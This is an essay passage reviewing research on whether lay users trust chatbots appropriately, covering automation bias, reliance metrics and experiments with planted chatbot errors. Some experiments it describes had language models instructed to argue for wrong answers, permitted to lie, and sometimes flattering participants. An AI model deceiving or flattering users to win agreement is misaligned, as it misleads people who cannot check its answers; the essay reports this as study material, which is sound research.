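# Do Ordinary Users Trust Chatbots the Right Amount, and Would That Justify Restricting Access?

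## What it means to trust a chatbot the right amount

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. Today's widely used chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Users ask about nearly everything, including matters of health, law and money in which they have no training.

A woman who takes a tablet for high blood pressure has hurt her back, and she asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a week. It replies with three clear paragraphs that name her tablet correctly and end with a recommendation. A pharmacist could probably tell at a glance whether the recommendation was sound. The woman asked because she can't tell, so she has to judge it almost entirely from the reply itself.

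Cases like hers raise an empirical question and an ethical one. The empirical question is whether lay users, meaning people with no professional training in the subject they ask about, can tell when a chatbot is wrong, and whether they follow or ignore its answers accordingly. The ethical question is whether, if they often cannot tell, companies or governments may limit what chatbots give the public for the users' own good. The empirical answer matters a great deal to the ethical question but does not settle it, partly because a person who loses access to the chatbot will turn to some other source, and may be no better at telling when that source is wrong.

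### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study automation distinguish trusting an adviser from taking the adviser's advice, though everyday speech treats them as nearly the same thing. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, adopting or acting on what the machine provides. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust leads to an intention to rely, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. People may also rely on a machine they don't trust, as when the woman with the bad back doubts the chatbot but follows its advice because the pharmacy is shut.

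A user's trust in a chatbot is based on her mental model of it, meaning her working beliefs about how it produces answers and where it fails. For example, she may think that it looks up each answer in a medical database, or that it is good at medicine and bad at arithmetic.

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people, but what people report is a poor guide to what they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found a correlation of .01 (95% confidence interval −.15 to .17) between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting. The survey measured trust and checking with one question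 each, the checking was self-reported, and 70% of respondents were students. The result makes a strong link unlikely for users of that kind but does not rule out a weak one.

### Matching the average and telling the cases apart

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two people decide answer by answer whether to follow it.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 64 | 76 |
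| Right answers rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong answers followed | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 16 |

Both users follow 80 answers, and the chatbot is right 80 times. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a chatbot overall and how often it is right, so both users are perfectly calibrated. But A follows 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so A's choices are unrelated to whether the answer is correct. B follows 95% of the right answers and only 20% of the wrong ones. B therefore shows discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones case by case, while A does not.

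The same table shows two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, which A does 16 times and B 4 times. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a right answer, which A also does 16 times and B 4 times. The counts match because anyone who follows exactly as many answers as are right must adopt one wrong answer for every right answer they don't follow. Perfect calibration therefore makes the two mistakes equally common but doesn't limit how common they are.

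Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.0. If an observer sees only whether A and B followed or rejected each answer, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.875. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses both measures to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence signal.

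Models are themselves only moderately good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUCs for models' confidence in their own answers, and most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. A chatbot that withheld its doubtful answers would spare users some of the work of judging what to trust, but it would also withhold correct answers on roughly that scale.

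User A seems to rely on the chatbot both too little and too much. A made the right call 68 times, counting both the right answers followed and the wrong ones rejected, but would have scored 80 by following every answer, which suggests too little reliance. A also accepted 16 of the 20 wrong answers, which suggests too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published experiments. To resolve it, they define the reliance level as how often a person follows the AI when it disagrees with the person's own judgement. They then split lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

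The split is easy to calculate if we assume that the questions are yes-or-no, that each user's own guess is always the opposite of the chatbot's, and that each question holds enough clues for an ideal reasoner to pick the right side. The ideal reasoner scores 100 and follows the chatbot exactly 80 times. The best blanket policy, always following, scores 80, so careful choice can add 20 points. A and B both follow at the ideal rate, so neither has any reliance loss. A's discrimination loss is 32 points, or 1.6 times the possible gain, and B's is 8 points, or 0.4 times. Without those clues, the best anyone can do is follow all 100 answers, and rejecting some of them only lowers A's expected score. This is one reason why relying without checking can sometimes be rational.

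### What the cockpit studies found

Psychologists were studying these mistakes well before chatbots, in people who worked with autopilots, alarms and control systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways automation goes wrong into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, commonly because of false alarms. When fires are very rare, even a good detector will ring mostly when nothing is burning, and operators learn to ignore it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must then work with the machine. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so an operator's misuse may result from a designer's or manager's decision.

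Lee and See tied these failures to trust. Trusting a machine beyond what it can do leads to misuse, and trusting it too little leads to disuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

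Automation bias is a narrower idea. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline cockpits, for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, when they follow the machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information themselves. These include errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert.

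*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment that best isolates the effect. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had 100 events to respond to over eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

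The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students working from the instruments alone missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

After the flights, the students guessed that the aid had been right about 81 or 82% of the time, but it had been right 94% of the time for both announcements and instructions. Judged by their average guess, they trusted the aid too little, yet they had followed about two in three of its wrong instructions with accurate gauges on the same screen. Their guesses may not match what they thought during the flights, but the results give reason to doubt that lowering people's general opinion of a machine would cure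 overreliance.

The aid also helped students respond correctly to more events, an average of 88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. It caused new errors but prevented more old ones, so counting only the new errors would have made it look harmful.

Professional skill gave little protection. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the trials with pilots, who flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like a Boeing 747-400's. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire, but when the alert system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down. Yet they correctly understood the alert's limits. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer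 to leave the engine running.

Skitka also tested some remedies with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. It made no difference to either kind of error to add a second crew member, add the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, or train students that they must check. Training that explained automation bias and both kinds of error reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the usual training, but did not change errors of omission.

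Complacency overlaps with all this, but it is mainly about attention. People watch a machine less closely than they should because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both problems, reports that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students were in that position because they were also busy with a joystick. Policy writing separates these terms less sharply. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" for over-relying on an automated system generally.

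### What changes with a chatbot

The students and the pilots always had the correct information in view, on gauges they knew how to read. The woman asking about ibuprofen can verify the chatbot's answer only by finding another source and understanding it. Some of what looks like automation bias in lay users may therefore be a lack of means to check the answer.

A chatbot also has no fixed error rate, unlike Skitka's aid, which was wrong on 12 events in 100 whoever was flying. A chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and even the wording of the question, so no single level of trust can match it. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which trust follows what a machine can do function by function, and not only as a whole. Chatbot users need a great deal of it, since they can ask about holiday plans and drug doses in the same text box. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues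 (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that this generality can create an illusion of competence at everything.

Unlike a fire alarm, a language model answers in prose, and it can state an invented fact as fluently, and often as confidently, as a true one. Ibrahim and colleagues think users tend to mistake this polish for reliability. An answer can also be only partly right. Our patient might accept a warning about side effects but ignore the advice on dose, and it is not obvious whether an observer should then record that she relied on the chatbot.

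She can also ask follow-up questions. Pyae notes that older decision aids often gave users no practical way to check an answer at the moment of decision, whereas a chatbot user can quickly compare facts with outside sources, regenerate the answer or ask for the reasoning. But only the outside sources are independent of the chatbot, and a long exchange may shape how a person frames the problem in ways that no single answer reveals.

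Finally, many questions have no established correct answer. If someone asks whether to leave a job, there may be no wrong answer. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging by outcomes, so that a person overrelies if they relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. This definition makes overreliance measurable in these cases, but it also counts people as overrelying when they follow sound advice that turns out badly.

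### How experiments measure reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this design. The first answer shows whether a person who ends up agreeing with the AI already agreed before seeing its advice. Researchers can then compute the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, they can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first answer. Someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

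This design has also led to a stricter definition of overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person was right at first, received wrong advice and switched. The older definition would also include someone who began wrong and then accepted wrong advice. There are two corresponding measures of success. One is how often people kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, and the other is how often they switched when they were wrong and the AI was right. Two papers can therefore report quite different rates of overreliance from the same behaviour.

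The stricter meaning fits lay users poorly, because many of them have no initial answer to abandon. The three-step design requires them to give one, which probably also makes them more careful than they would be at home, since Raees and Papangelis list pushing people to think before they accept advice as one of the few interventions that improve reliance.

In other experiments, researchers plant errors in the outputs and ask participants to accept or reject each one. In *Bias in the Loop*, for instance, 2,784 people saw tables from corporate greenhouse-gas reports and had to accept or flag the values an AI extracted from them. Planting errors gives exact counts for every cell of the table for users A and B, so it measures discrimination as well as calibration. But it can't easily reproduce ordinary use, because people assigned to find mistakes are looking for them, and the errors a researcher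 invents may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes. About a third of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI.

A looser design gives participants a task and a chatbot and lets them choose whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. This comes closest to real use. Researchers can also see people delegating what they should have done themselves, or never asking when asking would have helped, which they can't see when advice arrives automatically. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources as well. But each person sees different answers to different questions, and those who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, so a good score may reflect easy questions rather than good judgement.

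None of these designs shows whether people are better off with the chatbot unless some participants work without it, as half of Skitka's students did. Only about five of the 22 reviewed experiments measured what advice added over having none. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, which is closer to a strength when the question is about lay users, though Raees and Papangelis treat it as a weakness. But those participants often had no stake in what they were judging. A patient deciding about her own tablets has more reason to be careful, and perhaps more reason to want a particular answer.

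## How people respond when a chatbot is wrong

Planting mistakes in a chatbot's answers is the surest way to find out whether lay users catch them. Three research teams did this in 2026, using reasoning puzzles, questions about films and questions about science. Relying on planted errors is a weakness of all three teams' work, but their tasks and designs differ enough that a result common to all three deserves some weight.

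### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT, which was on the survey page. A hidden prompt made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each with a short explanation.

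In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 who had one got 71.0% right on puzzles where its answer was right and 31.5% on puzzles where it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

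The figure of 79.8% is easy to misread. The planted error was the answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and the group without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it anyway, so they don't meet the stricter definition of overreliance, which requires that a person start out right. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. (Averaged over right and wrong answers, access left people slightly ahead, at about 51%.)

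That fall includes both people who used the chatbot and people who didn't, but the two groups can be separated in Study 2. Of its 485 participants, 315 opened the chat at least twice. With no time limit, these users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, participants with no time limit got 46.9% right. Those who opened the chat once or never scored about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Participants chose whether to open the chat, so part of the difference between users and non-users may come from the kind of person who opens a chatbot. That can't explain the gap between 80.0% and 20.4%, because the same people produced both scores and the puzzles with wrong answers were chosen at random.

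Other participants in Study 2 had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their scores fell across the board, and regular users of the chatbot got 12.1% right when it was wrong. The experimenters counted a timeout as a wrong answer, which accounts for some of the drop.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found a similar split in a separate experiment with a different assistant, Theta. Participants got 67% of questions right when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. They also spent less time on the questions Theta got wrong (about 63 seconds, compared with 71 for those it got right) and asked fewer follow-up questions. One explanation in the paper is that people's own intuitions on these questions were mistaken. People have no reason to pause over an error that matches what they already think, and this probably applies to Shaw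 and Nave's puzzles too.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a defined task but keeps reasoning, as an accountant does with a calculator. They also intend the term to be broader than automation bias, which shows up as particular errors, while surrender is a general willingness to leave judgment to the machine. The term belongs to a theory in which AI forms a "System 3" alongside the fast and slow systems of thought described in psychology, but the experimental results don't depend on that theory.

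The researchers measured surrender by looking at every occasion on which someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer. They counted it as surrender if the person adopted the answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. Across all three studies, 73.2% of these occasions were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

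This count is based only on people's answers, so it can't show whether they surrendered their own thinking to the chatbot. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed would still count as surrendering. It is safer to conclude that people adopted most of the wrong answers they saw, through an unknown mixture of carelessness and honest error.

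### What pay and feedback changed

In Study 3, 238 of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had answered correctly. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% for participants who had neither pay nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were more selective rather than more suspicious of every answer.

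Pay and feedback also helped people working without the chatbot. On the one puzzle that each participant did alone, those given pay and feedback scored 64.2%, against 42.4% for those without. When the chatbot was wrong, the scores were 45.5% and 30.7%. Compared with what similar people scored alone, a wrong chatbot lowered scores by about 19 points with pay and feedback and about 12 points without. The comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle alone, and I would not rely on the difference between 19 and 12. But it gives no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers. They seem to have worked largely by getting people to solve the puzzles themselves, which gave them an answer to compare with the chatbot's.

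Shaw and Nave gave pay and feedback together, so the study can't separate their effects. Its setting also differs from ordinary use. A chatbot that is wrong half the time on short puzzles is much worse than current ones, so people might notice sooner that it is unreliable. But the experimenters told online participants not to use outside aids, while someone at home can look things up.

### Giving up "I don't know"

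People can also protect themselves from a bad answer by declining to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when a chatbot is at hand. Across five experiments, 3,132 people got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

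The team picked details that few people write about online, so that a language model trained on text would tend to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Some stronger models they tried, including GPT-5.5, got many of the questions right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a bad adviser, but not how bad chatbots generally are.

In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to reply, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with recorded answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference.

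People with AI also answered fewer questions correctly: 9.2%, compared with 27.5% for people without AI, in the pooled conditions with no money at stake. They got fewer right despite attempting more questions, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given.

Study 2 asked participants how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI and with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 and people were right 28% of the time, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and people were right 10% of the time.

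Studies 2 to 4 also put small sums at stake. Half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. The stakes made people more careful with the AI. In Study 3, participants with money at stake asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without, and got 16% right, compared with 11%. But they declined only 8% of the questions, while people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41%. At the rates in Study 4, the average person would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it. The basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence.

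The team had predicted that AI would reduce the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but it didn't in any of the three studies. Money raised the rate of declining by a few points at most with AI, and by a broadly similar amount without it. Larger stakes might have more effect, since ten cents gives people little reason to think hard about a detail in a cartoon.

Following a tool that is usually reliable can be sensible for someone who has no better information, and nobody had told the participants that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the chatbot's advice can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but this judges the choice by facts the participants didn't have. Their confidence of about 76 is roughly what someone would report if they believed the chatbot was right three times in four.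 The experiments do show that people trusted an unnamed chatbot that much from the start, on questions where it deserved almost no trust, and that nothing in its answers made them trust it less. Whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is mostly good is untested, though doing so would then be less harmful.

### Learning which assistant to trust

A user might start with too much trust and correct it with experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

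The assistant was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the experimenters assigned it. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who ended up choosing the assistant's answer to that question.

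| Experiment | Last question | Feedback after each question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the person was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the person was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | The one the person was most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | The one the person was most confidently right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |

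People followed a helpful assistant much more than an unhelpful one when they got feedback, but without feedback the assistant's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the unhelpful assistant more often (48%) than the helpful one (38%), but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Experiment 3 provides the strongest evidence because participants were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

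Feedback mattered so much because participants who never learned the right answers could not tell the helpful assistant from the unhelpful one by counting disagreements. Each participant felt sure about all the early questions, but the experimenters had chosen two that the person had got right and two that they had got wrong. The unhelpful assistant contradicted the two right answers and agreed with the two wrong ones. The helpful assistant did the reverse, so both assistants agreed twice and disagreed twice.

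People could have learned something about an assistant's reliability from their disagreements with it. In Experiment 2, people gave in to the helpful assistant in 83% of early disagreements and to the unhelpful one in 53%. Part of that gap was there on the first question, before any assistant had a record, so people were evidently somewhat harder to talk out of a right answer than a wrong one. But to learn from this, a person who held out had to conclude that the assistant had been mistaken, and then count the mistake against it on the next question. It seems that people didn't do this, and went into the next conversation as trusting as before.

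In Experiment 1, the screen showed participants the correct answer after each conversation. Over the four early questions, the unhelpful assistant's success in disagreements fell from 56% to 35%, while the helpful one's rose from 80% to 95%. Participants rated the unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still took its answer on the last question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were close to guessing on that question.

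Feedback also had a drawback, which showed on the last question in Experiment 3. Every assistant argued for a wrong answer to people who had answered correctly and were, on average, 95% sure. Among people using the helpful assistant, 67% of those who had seen its perfect record gave up their right answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. People learned from feedback how much to trust the assistant overall, but not how to notice the one time it was wrong. Seeing a good record seems to have made the error harder to notice.

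The design makes people look worse at unaided learning than they may be. Outside a laboratory, an always-wrong assistant would constantly contradict someone who knows the subject fairly well, but the balanced questions removed that clue. Unlike most real chatbots, these models were also trying to win an argument. They were allowed to lie, but GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, still sometimes gave in, usually when defending a false answer. The participants in those experiments were psychology undergraduates with no money at stake, and five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use.

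### Chatbots compared with human advisers

Without chatbots, many people would ask someone they know. Experiment 4 partially compared chatbot and human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and gave each either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, without saying which, and everyone received feedback. Across the five questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

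A good record made people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, but not a human's. On the last question, 90% of people followed a GPT-5 assistant that had been right throughout, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain. People noticed how often their human advisers had been right but didn't rate the accurate ones as more reliable.

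The advisers' messages suggest a reason. A typical GPT-5 message was about four times as long as a human one. When arguing for a right answer, GPT-5 made a false statement in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers. One human adviser said that helium lets a balloon defy gravity, and a listener could reasonably discount a correct conclusion that came with an explanation like that.

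These advisers were other lay people, and the experimenters made them argue against their own view about half the time. A friend giving an honest opinion would probably do better, and a pharmacist much better. So the experiment compares a chatbot with a rather weak version of the advice people might otherwise get.

People may also prefer a chatbot's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to a person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may defer less about charity, which depends partly on their own values, than about a physics question, where they assume that someone knows the answer.

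### Who is most susceptible

In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, trust in AI was the strongest predictor of accepting wrong answers. With each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds that a person adopted a wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, were 4.36 times as high. Those odds were multiplied by 0.37 for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence (skill at novel reasoning problems) and by 0.46 for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking).

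The protective traits were less consistent across studies. In Study 2, neither intelligence nor need for cognition reliably predicted whether people followed the chatbot once they had opened it, but trust did. But participants filled in the trust scale after the puzzles, and someone who has just followed a chatbot seven times may report more trust as a result.

This result seems to conflict with Pyae's survey, which found almost no link between trusting chatbots and double-checking their answers. Both findings could hold if trust affects what people do with an answer in front of them but has little to do with how often they check in general, or if people misreport how often they check.

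*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on using chatbots to search for information, found that trust was associated with more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate answers when it was wrong. Digital literacy helped people find the right answer when the chatbot gave a wrong one.

Jones and colleagues also found that need for cognition protected people, but only slightly. The assistant's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation. People who rated their knowledge of physics, logic or probability higher got more of the original questions right, but the assistant persuaded them just as easily. Someone with a little knowledge of a subject may therefore be less protected than they think, although few of these participants called themselves advanced in any subject.

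The odds that the assistant would win the disagreement were also about two and a half times as high when its opening message flattered the participant. The experimenters did not assign flattery at random, so the difference may partly reflect which participants were already inclined to agree.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

From the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice, we can calculate the discrimination score used for users A and B, where 0.5 is guessing. If people can only follow or reject the advice, the score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates (right minus wrong).

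| Experiment | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.56 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.53 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.48 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.54 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.67 |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4, GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.58 |
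| Experiment 4, human advisers | 65% | 33% | 0.66 |

Shaw and Nave's rows cover only the times people opened the chat. The last two rows cover only the final question, on which the adviser always disagreed with people and tried to persuade them. Even so, the scores are strikingly low. Without pay and feedback, the puzzle-solvers scored much closer to user A than to user B, who scored 0.875. They also scored below the 0.70 to 0.85 that models commonly reach when rating their own answers to other kinds of questions. People seem to have done better with human advisers than with GPT-5, but the difference is not statistically reliable.

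People's ability to tell true claims from false ones came mostly from what they already knew. Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that someone 50% confident in their own answer was about equally likely to accept a true claim and a false one. Someone 90% confident was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. This is a problem for lay users, who mostly ask about things they are unsure of. Even confident people were often mistaken on these deliberately tricky questions, where 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

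People's confidence after consulting a chatbot was a poor guide to whether it had been right. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In Study 3, people were more often right on the puzzles they felt surer about, but their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. With Theta, people were slightly more confident when the assistant was wrong.

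Experiments on matching faces are more encouraging. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged each pair of faces before they saw any AI advice. When the advice contradicted them and was wrong, those who rejected it were more confident than those who made mistakes. Participants were also suspicious of correct advice and gained no confidence from accepting it. Unlike people asking a chatbot about medicine, they had committed to an answer first and could find the evidence they needed in the photographs.

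### Which questions give feedback

If people learn how far to trust a chatbot mainly by finding out when it was wrong, their trust depends heavily on how often they find out. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants who learned that a chatbot's answer was correct rated their willingness to use it again at 3.58 on average, compared with 1.76 for those who learned that it was incorrect. Watching a machine at work may also help. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people at first attributed more confidence to a robot than to a person, and that this illusion faded as they watched the robot make choices.

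Users get feedback on some everyday answers within minutes. A spreadsheet formula returns an error, a menu setting isn't where the chatbot said it was, or a recipe fails. This feedback can mislead, since a formula may run without an error and still give the wrong total.

Other answers take months or years to test. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples. By the time the result is known, the person may have forgotten what the chatbot said, and many other things will have affected the outcome. A rejected job application doesn't show that the chatbot's advice on the covering letter was bad. Some questions never get a decisive answer, such as what caused a war, whether a political argument is sound or how a friend would have reacted to an apology that nobody made.

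Medical questions span this range. Someone who asks how to remove a splinter will soon know whether the method worked. The woman who asked about ibuprofen probably won't learn whether the advice was good. Her back is likely to improve whatever the chatbot told her, and if the tablets raise her blood pressure, she may not feel it.

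## What people believe about chatbots and what makes them check

People who rarely learn whether a chatbot was right have to judge it on other grounds. The woman who asked about ibuprofen can go by her beliefs about chatbots in general and by how this answer reads. She could also check it elsewhere if something prompts her to.

### What people think a chatbot is

A user's mental model of a chatbot affects which mistakes she expects. If she thinks of it as a search engine, she'll assume that every answer comes from a web page, so the worst it can do is pick a bad one. If she thinks of it as a medical database, she'll expect a blank result when an entry is missing, not an invented one. If she thinks of it as a doctor, she'll take a confident tone as a good sign, since a decent doctor hesitates when unsure. A user who knows that the chatbot predicts likely text has the clearest reason to expect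 invented answers, especially on obscure subjects. But many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so someone who thinks of them only as text predictors may reject answers that have good sources.

Users' own descriptions are vaguer than any of these models. When Pyae asked frequent users to describe the chatbot's role, they called it something like a tool or an assistant in most of the 132 substantive replies, and used words such as mentor, friend or teammate in roughly 15–20%. One person called it "my secretary who knows everything", which describes the chatbot's job but not how it gets its knowledge.

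Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses from a chatbot. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they had expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy on the whole, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Tolsdorf and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned rather than probabilistic, and judge it by surface cues such as how useful it seems.

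Finding no faults in a machine is a reason to trust it more only if the person checking would recognise a fault. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and a user notices one error in five. The chance that she sees no errors in ten answers is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%. With a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is about 90%. Seeing no errors is therefore weak evidence about which of the two she is using. If she could spot every error, the chances would be 11% and 60%, and seeing none would be good evidence that she was using the better chatbot.

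### What people learn from the errors they catch

Many users already know that chatbots invent things. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 German-speaking adults about ChatGPT in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used such tools, 82% had heard of hallucinations (plausible but false output) and 68% said they had come across one. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had, including one who wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

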